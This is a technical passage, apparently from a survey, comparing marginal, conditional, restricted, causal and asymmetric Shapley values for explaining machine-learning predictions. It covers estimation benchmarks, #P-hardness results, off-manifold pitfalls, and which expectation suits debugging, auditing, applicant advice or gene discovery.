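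| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Red wine, 11 | Census income, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Weighted rows | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.39 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
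| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Frye and colleagues' network | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Olsen and colleagues' network | 1.17 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The gap was largest on the abalone data, where every pair of features had a correlation above 0.775. On the wine and census data, Frye and colleagues' network scored worse than marginal sampling. A poor conditional estimator can therefore approximate the conditional expectation less accurately than marginal sampling, which ignores dependence between features.

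Regressions performed best when they resembled the explained model. Random forests, for example, performed best on the wine data, where the explained model was also a random forest. But training them on the census data took 98 days of processor time.

Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal sampling if the features are almost independent, a parametric method (such as the Gaussian or copula method) if its assumptions roughly hold, and otherwise a generative method or separate regressions.

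### The shapr package and newer estimators

Most of these methods are available in the R package shapr. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's changelog, version 1.0.0 added VAEAC, separate and surrogate regressions, and a method for purely categorical data. That version can also add coalitions in stages and stop once the estimates converge. Version 1.0.8 followed on 20 January 2026. Python users can call the package through the shaprpy wrapper, which runs the model in Python and almost everything else in R.

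*shapr* (2025), the paper on the package, warns that marginal Shapley values can be misleading when features are highly dependent. This objection concerns the marginal value function itself, so it applies even when the marginal Shapley values are exact.

Newer work tries to speed up estimation or measure its uncertainty. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) proposes faster approximations and compares them with two methods from shapr. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks already trained on many other tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. This could avoid fitting a new model for every coalition. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) combines copulas with influence functions, which describe how much a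 single observation changes an estimate.

### When exact computation is feasible

Even if we knew the distribution of the features, adding up the contributions over all coalitions could take too long, in the sense that the time could grow faster than polynomially with the number of features and the size of the model and data. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

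Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for independent features, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, and it gives a short proof that some models are #P-hard to explain. Let f return 1 if its M binary inputs satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise, and let each input be 1 with probability 1/2. The average output is then the number of solutions divided by 2^M. The Shapley values add up to f(x) minus this average, so

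number of solutions = 2^M · [ f(x) − Σ_i φ_i ]

Anyone who could compute the Shapley values quickly could therefore count the solutions quickly. For the formula "x1 or x2" and the input (1,1), each Shapley value is 0.125, so the two sum to 0.25, and 4·(1 − 0.25) gives the correct count of 3.

For the other direction, Van den Broeck and colleagues calculate the average output under several altered sets of probabilities. They use these averages to recover the total value of all coalitions of each size, then compute the Shapley values from those totals.

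With independent features, computing exact Shapley values therefore takes polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, and sums or averages of trees. It also takes polynomial time for certain logical circuits in which probabilities can be combined by addition and multiplication, as Arenas and colleagues also showed. But it is #P-hard for the probabilities from a logistic regression, even though the model's log-odds are linear and therefore easy to explain.

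With dependent features, conditional Shapley values become hard to compute even for a model that returns a single feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that this case is #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of a dataset. Each v(S) is easy to compute in one pass through the rows. For such a distribution, marginal Shapley values are averages over separate rows, but computing the conditional v(S) requires dividing by the number of rows that match S, which changes from coalition to coalition. The proof relates the Shapley values to the sum of 2^m(S) over all coalitions, where m(S) is the number of matching rows, and computing this sum is #P-hard.

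Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extend the comparison to hidden Markov models, distributions in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences their values. For decision trees, sums of trees and linear regression, the results are:

| Value function | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
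|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Conditional | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Marzouk and colleagues list computing Shapley values with conditional expectations for a dataset as NP-hard, which is a weaker claim than the #P-hardness that Van den Broeck and colleagues proved.

Shapley values can also be hard to compute with marginal expectations. Marzouk and colleagues prove that even Baseline Shapley values, which need only one model run per coalition, are NP-hard to compute for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote. If the ensemble averages the trees' numerical outputs instead, the values can be computed in polynomial time, because each tree can be explained separately.

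## Which expectation suits which purpose

Conditional expectations are hard to estimate and can give nonzero attributions to features that the model ignores. Marginal expectations avoid both problems, but they require running the model on off-manifold inputs, which combine feature values that do not occur together in the data. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary, and marginal attributions depend on those outputs.

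### Models that agree on all real data

Suppose the two features of the worked example always agree, so that only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, each half the time. The three models below make the same predictions for both. The table gives their outputs for the two inputs that never occur and their attributions for the input (1,1):

| Model | f(0,0) | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | Marginal φ_1, φ_2 | Conditional φ_1, φ_2 |
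|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1(1 + x2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x2(1 + x1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x1(10x2 − 8) | 0 | 2 | −8 | 0 | −1.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The marginal v({1}) is the average of f(1,0) and f(1,1). For the third model this is ½(−8) + ½(2) = −3, below the average prediction of 1, so feature 1 gets a negative attribution. The three models give the same outputs on real data, so no test on that data could distinguish them. Their conditional attributions are also equal, because these are computed only from those outputs.

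Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that it is easy to find models that give the same outputs on real cases but different marginal attributions. If M features depend on only d underlying quantities, the data satisfy M − d equations. For example, a weight in kilograms and the same weight in pounds satisfy x2 − 2.2x1 = 0. Adding a multiple of x2 − 2.2x1 to any of the model's inputs leaves its outputs on real cases unchanged, but changes its outputs on off-manifold inputs and therefore the marginal attributions. A developer could use this freedom to choose a model with the explanation they want, so marginal attributions can be deliberately misleading.

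They used census data on about 49,000 people to demonstrate the problem. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate, but its average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The two models' conditional attributions were similar.

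The zero correctly describes the function, because changing the sex entry no longer changes the output. It does not mean that the new model treats men and women more equally, because other features, such as being a husband or a wife, still carry the same information.

A defender of marginal values can also reply that the three models in the table are different functions. That difference matters if unusual inputs may reach the model later, for example through a data-entry error or a change in the population, but much less if the user wants to understand predictions for ordinary cases.

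### Errors that splicing can cause

Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of outliers. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were instead readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, found these outliers with 100% accuracy.

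An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations failed, and at the highest noise level two-thirds did. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation produces outliers of its own, because copying features from a row with the other hidden value creates a mixture of zeros and ones.

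The test assumes that the forest flags a point for the same reason the point is unusual. That is plausible for a perfectly accurate detector, but the assumption favours explanations of the data over explanations of the particular forest. Frye and colleagues also knew the true conditional distributions, which users normally have to estimate.

Marginal attributions can also mislead when averaged over many predictions. If we explain the predicted probability of each case's true class and average the results, the attributions add up to a measure of the model's accuracy above a baseline. In one simulation, severely ill patients received more intensive treatment and died more often, although treatment slightly reduced the risk for patients of equal severity. Treatment intensity had a negative average marginal attribution, as if it made the model less accurate, but its conditional attribution was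 positive. In a neural network that predicted the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, one of several closely related size measurements also had a large negative marginal attribution.

Conditional values have a further advantage if the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones. In that case, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, and the attributions describe how informative each feature is about the outcome itself.

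Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use. Their random forest used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. These gains matched the original forest's conditional values, but not its marginal values. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gave values closer to the marginal ones, with more credit for the most predictive feature. Frye and colleagues attribute the extra credit to trees splitting on such features first, which fits the worked example, where the root feature also received extra credit.

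### The case against both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two expectations a "catch-22". They illustrate the off-manifold problem with a model that has three inputs, X1, X2 and X3 = X1·X2. If the explained input has x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, then x3 must be 6, but a background row may supply −1, and the model then has to produce an output for an impossible input.

We can avoid this problem by treating the product as part of the model and explaining f(x1, x2, x1x2) as a function of x1 and x2 alone. The software then recalculates the product whenever it changes x1 or x2. This works for engineered features with a known formula, but not for measurements that are merely correlated.

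Their objection to conditional values is that the attributions depend on which features we list. Adding an unused copy of feature 2 to the worked example lowered feature 1's conditional attribution from 0.65 to 0.57. Feature 1 contributes 0.9 if it comes before feature 2 and its copy, and 0.4 if it comes after either. With one copy in the list, it comes before both in only a third of the orders:

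φ_1 = (1/3)·0.9 + (2/3)·0.4 = 0.57

Two audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers because one included a redundant column.

One response is to require that a cause come before its effects in every order. Kumar and colleagues write that if the copy is an effect of feature 2, it then gets zero and the other attributions return to their original values. The copy does get zero, but the other attributions generally don't return to their original values. Three orders put feature 2 before its copy, and feature 1 comes first in only one of them. If all three have equal weight, feature 1 still gets 0.57 and feature 2 gets 0.53. Restoring the original 0.65 and 0.45 requires extra weight on the order that starts with feature 1.

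Grouping correlated features works better here. If feature 2 and its copy always join a coalition together, feature 1 gets 0.65 and the pair gets 0.45. The analyst still has to decide which features to group, which is difficult when correlations are strong but not perfect.

Marginal values avoid this problem only if the model ignores the copy. A model trained on both columns may use either or both, and its marginal attributions follow that split even though the split doesn't affect predictions on real data.

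Kumar and colleagues also raise a problem that occurs even when features are independent. In the model x1·x2, where the features are independent and both have mean zero, the input (10, 0.1) gives an output of 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. For any product of such features, every feature gets an equal share regardless of its value. Marginal and conditional expectations agree here, so the problem comes from how the Shapley formula divides an interaction. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, and that explanation methods should start from specific uses.

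### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that both expectations are meaningful and that the choice between them depends on the application. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values as "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among features.

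In the discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, Lundberg explains why no method can always show which features a model uses while staying on-manifold. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one. If we can only change inputs and observe outputs, we have to try an input where the features differ to find out which one the model uses, and any such input is off-manifold. For example, the first two models in the table above differ only at (1,0) and (0,1).

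Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee show how credit moves as correlation increases, using the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and the input (1,1,1). The features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have correlation ρ, the conditional attributions become

φ_1 = 1, φ_2 = 2 + ρ/2, φ_3 = 3 − ρ/2

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the conditional attributions are 2.4 for feature 2 and 2.6 for feature 3, while the marginal attributions stay at 2 and 3. Sampling error also grew with the correlation, so the conditional values took longer to estimate.

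They then predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so body mass index had a marginal attribution of zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features became less important. They suggest this could help detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they note that a simple correlation analysis could also do this.

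The loan experiment simulates an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

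This result follows almost directly from the design. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so replacing feature j with its mean lowers the log-odds by β_j(x_j − E[X_j]), which is the feature's marginal attribution. No ranking could do better on this test. The experiment confirms that marginal values predict the effect of overwriting inputs in a linear model, but it does not test whether an applicant could make these changes. Applicants cannot change their age, and paying off a loan may reduce their savings.

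The biological experiment represents a search for genes that affect a disease. It used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a linear model with a lasso penalty and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions.

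The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking at every position in the list, and both did better than a random ranking. The lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, which helps when the lasso has selected the wrong gene.

Changing the model can have the same effect as using conditional values. If two genes are nearly identical and have a total effect of 2, the lasso penalty is the same for coefficients of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. Elastic Net adds a penalty on squared coefficients, which is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it tends to split the effect between the genes. Marginal values recovered more true genes from an Elastic Net model than from a lasso model, and the researchers considered this about as effective as using conditional values with the lasso.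 Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

The experiment supports spreading credit among correlated genes when the aim is to list candidates for further tests. It does not show that conditional values identify causes, because a gene that merely correlates with one of the 40 also receives credit. The simulated response was also linear, and real responses may not be.

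### Two compromises

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, try to limit the influence of unlikely inputs. They multiply the model's output by the probability (or, for continuous features, the density) of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) · p(x_S, b_R)

They call this the joint baseline value function. Unlike in Baseline Shapley, an input with probability near zero contributes almost nothing.

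Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms. One axiom limits how much v can change when the model changes only for unlikely inputs. Conditional expectations violate it because they divide by the probability of the known values. Suppose a value of x1 occurs in one case in 1,000. Changing the model's output only for those cases leaves 99.9% of predictions as they were, but it can completely change the conditional v({1}) when the input being explained has that value. This is consistent with the guarantee from Frye and colleagues, which covers only models that agree on every input that can occur.

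In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues altered a sex-biased model but kept more than 99% of its predictions the same. The marginal attribution for sex fell sharply, and two estimates of the conditional attribution fell by more than half. The joint baseline attribution hardly changed. For one of the conditional estimates, they left the explained model unchanged and altered the surrogate that estimates v, so that result shows a weakness of the estimator.

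The drawback of this robustness is that the attributions explain f·p instead of f. In the original worked example, with a baseline of (0,0), the attributions for (1,1) are 0.45 and 0.35. They add up to 0.8, although the prediction is 2 higher than at the baseline. Even a constant model can have non-zero attributions. If the model always returns 1, feature 1 gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for the input (1,0), only because (1,0) is less common than (0,0).

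Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics give an example of the opposite error in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Two features have independent standard normal distributions, and the model returns exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), so x1 cancels out of f·p, the product of the model's output and the density. As a result, x1 gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

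They propose drawing missing features as in the marginal version, but discarding any completed input that falls outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | (x_S, X_R) in Z ]

Z could contain all inputs above a certain density, or those that a classifier labels realistic. The model's behaviour outside Z then has no effect on the Shapley values. Taufiq and colleagues' value function averages f over a distribution, and they prove that no other distribution that gives this property is closer to the marginal one.

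The result can depend strongly on Z. In the worked example, a probability threshold of 0.05 keeps all four inputs and gives the marginal attributions, 0.8 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only (0,0) and (1,1), gives 0.5 to each feature, and raises the average prediction from 0.9 to 1. If one feature is an exact copy of another, restricted values divide the credit equally even when the model uses only one, so they lack the main advantage of marginal values. With continuous features that satisfy an exact equation, almost every draw may fall outside Z.

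Taufiq and colleagues compared marginal, conditional and restricted Shapley values on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85, using a model that depended only on feature 1. Feature 1 always ranked higher under marginal values. Feature 2 ranked higher for 4% of the inputs under restricted values and for more than 30% under conditional values. After they changed the model outside the region containing 99.9% of the data, feature 2 ranked higher for more than half of the inputs under marginal values and for about 10% under restricted values.

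The researchers also tested the methods on criminal-justice and crime data, using models that depended only on race for realistic inputs and on unrelated columns for other inputs. Restricted values never ranked an unrelated column first, while the other methods did so more often than they ranked race first. But the researchers used the same region Z to alter the models and to calculate the restricted values, whereas in practice nobody knows exactly where a model's behaviour becomes unreliable.

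### Adding causal knowledge

Marginal and conditional values take no account of which features cause which. Heskes and colleagues define causal Shapley values with

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The formula resembles the one Janzing and colleagues used to justify marginal expectations, but here the intervention changes the real feature rather than the model's input. This also changes the variables the feature affects, but not its causes.

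Suppose X1 causes X2 in the worked example. Setting X1 to 1 makes X2 = 1 more likely, so v({1}) has the conditional value of 1.8. Setting X2 to 1 has no effect on X1, so v({2}) has the marginal value of 1.0. The attributions are 0.95 for feature 1 and 0.15 for feature 2. Feature 1's attribution consists of 0.8 from its direct effect on the prediction and 0.15 from its indirect effect through feature 2.

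Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional expectation but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. They give up the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. The table compares the two methods for different assumptions about the same data:

| Assumption | Causal φ_1, φ_2 | Asymmetric conditional φ_1, φ_2 |
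|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| A hidden common cause | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.65, 0.45 |
| Each affects the other | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.45 |

When two features are correlated because of a common cause, setting one has no effect on the other, so causal Shapley values equal marginal ones. Asymmetric conditional Shapley values are the same whether the features share a cause or influence each other, because neither assumption restricts the order in which features are added.

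The first two causal pairs are also the path-dependent TreeSHAP values for the trees with feature 1 and feature 2 at the root. In this example, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same values as assuming that the root feature causes the other one, but the order of a tree's splits is not evidence of causation.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values also credit the season, which affects the temperature, so they explain the two days differently. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season.

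Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation closer to how people think, but they did not test this with users. They also point out that asymmetric values can be unstable. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and all four inputs are equally likely. Each feature then gets 1/4 for an input with output 1. If we declare that feature 1 causally precedes feature 2, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if feature 1 has no effect on feature 2. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

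Neither method needs a complete causal graph. The *shapr* package implements both. The user puts groups of features in causal order and, for causal Shapley values, also states which groups have a hidden common cause. The user often cannot confirm these choices from the data alone. All four rows of the table above describe the same distribution, but the attribution of feature 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.95 across them.

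### Matching the expectation to the question

Researchers have not agreed on whether marginal or conditional expectations should be the default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal view as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard. Users therefore have to choose based on the question they want to answer.

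**Debugging a model.** A developer who wants to know which inputs drive a prediction should normally use marginal values. If a faulty sensor or broken data feed changes one column and leaves the others intact, the model receives off-manifold inputs, so its behaviour on them matters. The developer should also look at the artificial inputs behind a surprising attribution. For the third model in the first table, this would reveal the output of −8 for (1,0). If the model will never receive such inputs, the developer can use restricted values or more similar background rows to see how much the explanation depends on those inputs.

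**Auditing use of a protected feature.** An auditor may want to know whether the model uses race as an input, or whether its predictions differ by race through other features. Marginal Shapley values address the first question. Changing the race entry for many cases and rerunning the model is a more direct test, because positive and negative effects can cancel in a single Shapley value.

The second question requires conditional information. Suppose a model returns x1, which represents neighbourhood, and ignores race, which matches x1 in 80% of cases. Like the unused feature in the previous examples, race gets credit under conditional expectations but none under marginal ones. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would also give race 0 because the trees never split on it. But the average prediction is 0.8 for one racial group and 0.2 for the other, and comparing these averages shows the difference without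 Shapley values.

Frye, Rowat and Feige discuss a standard under which a sensitive feature may affect predictions only through approved features, such as the department a student applies to. Asymmetric values can help test whether a model meets this standard by placing the approved features before the sensitive one. In their census example, they instead placed age, sex, race and native country first, and sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional value but the largest asymmetric value. The auditor has to justify the order, because it can determine the result.

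For advising an applicant, marginal values are a better starting point than conditional ones, since changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change the decision. But even an exact marginal value may suggest the wrong change. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a standard normal distribution. An applicant with x = 1 has a score of 2 and the average score is 0, so the attribution is +2. This might suggest increasing x, but the applicant already has the highest possible score.

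An applicant needs to know which feasible changes would reverse the decision. A search over such changes, often called a counterfactual explanation, finds them directly. If changing one feature would also change others, as when someone uses savings to repay a debt, the search has to include those effects.

For scientific discovery, conditional values suit a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, provided that the model predicts well and the estimator is accurate. A model that spreads weight over correlated features, such as Elastic Net, may serve the same purpose with less computation. Either approach produces a list of candidates, such as genes, and showing that one of them causes the outcome requires an experiment or defensible causal assumptions.

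A researcher who knows part of the causal order can use it by computing asymmetric or causal Shapley values. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) argues for asymmetric conditional values as a measure of gene importance. It also states that marginal values are the same in symmetric and asymmetric form, which is true for additive models but not in general. In the worked example, placing feature 1 first changes the marginal attributions from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5.

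Published importance scores also need a measure of uncertainty. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, existing packages do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional Shapley importance. Until they do, researchers can at least repeat the whole analysis, including model training, on resampled data and check whether the same genes stay near the top.
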